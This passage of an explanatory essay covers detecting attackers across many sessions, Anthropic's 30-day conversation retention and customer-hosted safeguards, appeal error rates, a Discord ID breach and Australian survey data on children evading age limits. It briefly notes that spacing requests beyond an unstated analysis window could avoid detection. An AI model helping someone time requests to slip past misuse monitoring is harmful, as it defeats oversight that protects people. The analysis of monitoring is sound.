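Suppose 1 in 10,000 accounts belongs to an attacker, and a weak warning sign, such as scanning a server, appears in 40 percent of attackers' sessions and 10 percent of other people's. A session with the sign has a ratio of 0.4/0.1, or 4. A session without it has a ratio of 0.6/0.9, or 2/3, which is slight evidence of innocence. If k of n sessions contain the sign, then:

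odds of an attacker = (1 / 9,999) × 4ᵏ × (2/3)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The table applies this to an attacker who shows the sign in exactly 40 percent of sessions.

| Sessions | Sessions with the sign | Probability of an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 6 | 1.1% |
| 20 | 8 | 4.8% |
| 30 | 12 | 53% |
| 40 | 16 | 96% |

A system that counted the eight warning signs in the second row but ignored the 12 ordinary sessions would put the probability at 87 percent instead of 4.8 percent. It would flag people simply for using the service a lot.

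The calculation also assumes that everyone who isn't an attacker is equally likely to show the sign. If 1 in 1,000 accounts belongs to a penetration tester who shows it as often as attackers do, testers outnumber attackers ten to one. The probability that an account showing the sign belongs to an attacker then can't rise above about 9 percent, however many sessions the company examines. The company would need other evidence, such as a verified employer, to tell the two groups apart.

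The probability depends on how long the company keeps its records. With one session a day, a 30-day record raises it to about 50 percent. If an attacker works only every other day, the same record holds 15 sessions and the probability stays near 1 percent.

### Keeping conversations for 30 days

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began storing all prompts and answers from Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability for 30 days. The rule now also covers Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. It affected businesses with "zero data retention" agreements, under which Anthropic had checked each request and then discarded it. Nothing changed for consumers, because Anthropic already kept their conversations.

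Anthropic said the data would help it find and reduce false positives, as well as detect attacks that span many requests. It promised not to train new Claude models on the data. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says that staff can't read stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open one in limited circumstances, such as when an automated system flags it, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless a system has flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

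Many customers still objected. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* noted that using one of these models voided a zero-retention agreement for that traffic, with no way to opt out. Banks and law firms have rules about who may see confidential material, and some would have had to notify clients and rewrite contracts. Anthropic had expected the policy to be unpopular and acknowledged that it could hurt the business if competitors didn't do the same.

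The choice of 30 days is also hard to assess. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) notes that Anthropic argued for keeping data for "a meaningful period of time" without explaining why that should be 30 days. Anthropic also did not say how much of the record its software analyses together, which determines how far apart an attacker would have to space requests to avoid detection.

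Anthropic answered the privacy objection with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it announced in September and released as a public beta in late November. Customers still have to keep the data for 30 days, but they can keep it in their own cloud storage under their own encryption keys. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that the cloud provider runs Anthropic's software, which performs occasional 15-minute scans for signs of an attack. Alerts go to the customer, who decides what to do, and to Anthropic, which can't see the conversations behind them.

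Review by the customer's own staff suits a bank whose API key has been stolen, since the bank wants to catch the thief and its staff are allowed to read the material. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that human reviewers remain useful for confirming misuse and clearing false positives, and that many customers wanted those reviewers to be their own employees. The arrangement is weaker when the customer is misusing the model, because the customer is then investigating itself.

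The classifiers are also harder to correct because Anthropic can't use the stored conversations to train models or classifiers, even when a bank's analyst finds that an alarm was false. Anthropic may not learn about the false alarm unless the bank reports it.

While the system rolls out, Anthropic is letting eligible organisations use the Fable models with zero retention for their own internal applications. The real-time classifiers still check their requests, but Anthropic has no stored conversations to search for patterns. OpenAI announced a different approach in August, Private Safety Processing, which CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* describes as a way to monitor for misuse without keeping prompts or answers.

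### Appeals make mistakes too

An appeal is a second classification, usually with more evidence than the first. In the age example, the classifier restricts 45,000 adults by mistake and 90,000 minors correctly. Suppose 20 percent of these adults and 5 percent of these minors appeal, and reviewers accept 95 percent of the adults' appeals and 10 percent of the minors' appeals.

The appeals restore access to 8,550 adults and wrongly give it to 450 minors. Another 36,450 adults remain restricted, nearly all of whom never appealed. Two-thirds of the appeals succeed, although only a third of the restrictions were mistakes, so the success rate of appeals is a poor measure of the error rate of the original decisions.

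Under the EU's Digital Services Act, users can challenge a platform's decisions about their posts and accounts. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30 percent of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally. These reversals corrected many mistakes, but users chose which decisions to contest, so the 30 percent rate may not apply to decisions they didn't appeal.

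Far fewer cases reach an outside reviewer. Courthouse News reports that Appeals Centre Europe, the first body certified to hear them, received nearly 10,000 complaints up to August 2025. About a third were within its scope, and it had ruled on just over 1,500.

To learn what share of wrongly restricted users appeal, a company would have to audit the restricted users who didn't appeal. Companies seldom publish even how many users they restricted by mistake. IBTimes UK's *Meta Removes 1.5 Million Under-16 Accounts* (2026) gives Meta's count of the Facebook and Instagram accounts it has removed in Australia, but reports that Meta hasn't disclosed how many eligible users it wrongly affected.

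An appeal adds little if it repeats the original check. The Australian regulator found that some platforms let children retry the same facial age estimate more than ten times, when the recommended maximum was five. Even five may be too many. In the Australian technology trial, 13-year-olds had a 38 percent pass rate, and at that rate 91 percent would pass within five tries if the tries were independent. The real figure is probably lower, but checking a bank record would still be safer than repeating the facial age estimate.

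Collecting stronger evidence for appeals creates a risk that the evidence will be exposed. In 2025, an attacker broke into the systems of 5CA, which handled customer support for the chat service Discord, and tried to extort a ransom. Discord's *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025) says about 70,000 users may have had photos of their government IDs exposed. 5CA had used the photos to review age-related appeals. The attacker may also have obtained names, email addresses, partial payment details and messages to support staff.

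The people exposed were therefore users who had tried to correct a decision about their age, presumably including adults whom Discord had wrongly restricted. Deleting documents soon after a check, as Persona does for ChatGPT, limits how many a thief can take at once, but it doesn't help someone whose document is stolen before the deletion.

Discord (2026) later postponed its worldwide age checks to the second half of the year, saying it would add more ways to verify age and publish more about its vendors. It expects its existing systems to determine the age of over 90 percent of users automatically. Most people would then not have to submit documents, but the rest may still have to choose between restrictions and further checks.

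### Getting around a restriction

Some users avoid a restriction instead of appealing. The Australian survey asked 357 children under 16 why they still had social media accounts, and they could choose more than one reason.

| Reason | Share of children |
|---|---|
| The platform hadn't asked them to verify their age | 50.2% |
| The account listed their age as 16 or above | 37.1% |
| The age check got their age wrong | 18.2% |
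| They used another method, such as make-up or someone else's ID | 12.0% |
| A parent helped them get around the restriction | 10.9% |
| They opened a new account after losing one | 8.5% |
| They used a VPN, which can hide a user's location | 7.4% |
| They won an appeal | 2.5% |

VPNs and borrowed documents were less common than inaction by the platforms. The regulator suggests this was because few children needed a workaround, so these figures could rise as age checks improve. The appeals process wrongly granted access to the 2.5 percent, about nine children, who won an appeal.

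Some children also kept using restricted platforms after they no longer had their own account. They made up about 10 percent of all the children surveyed. The share with an account fell by 10.3 percentage points, but the share who had recently used a restricted platform fell by only 4.4 points, to 81.5 percent.

There were some signs that children moved to other services. Use of Pinterest, which the regulator didn't list as restricted, rose from 16.6 to 21.8 percent, and use of BeReal from 0.2 to 2.2 percent. Use of Reddit, which was on the restricted list, also rose, so some of these changes may be ordinary shifts in what children like.

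The survey covered only children the law was meant to restrict. Adults and security researchers whom an AI service wrongly restricts have similar options, such as using a colleague's account or a competitor's model. If they switch without complaining, the company loses customers and its count of reported mistakes stays low.
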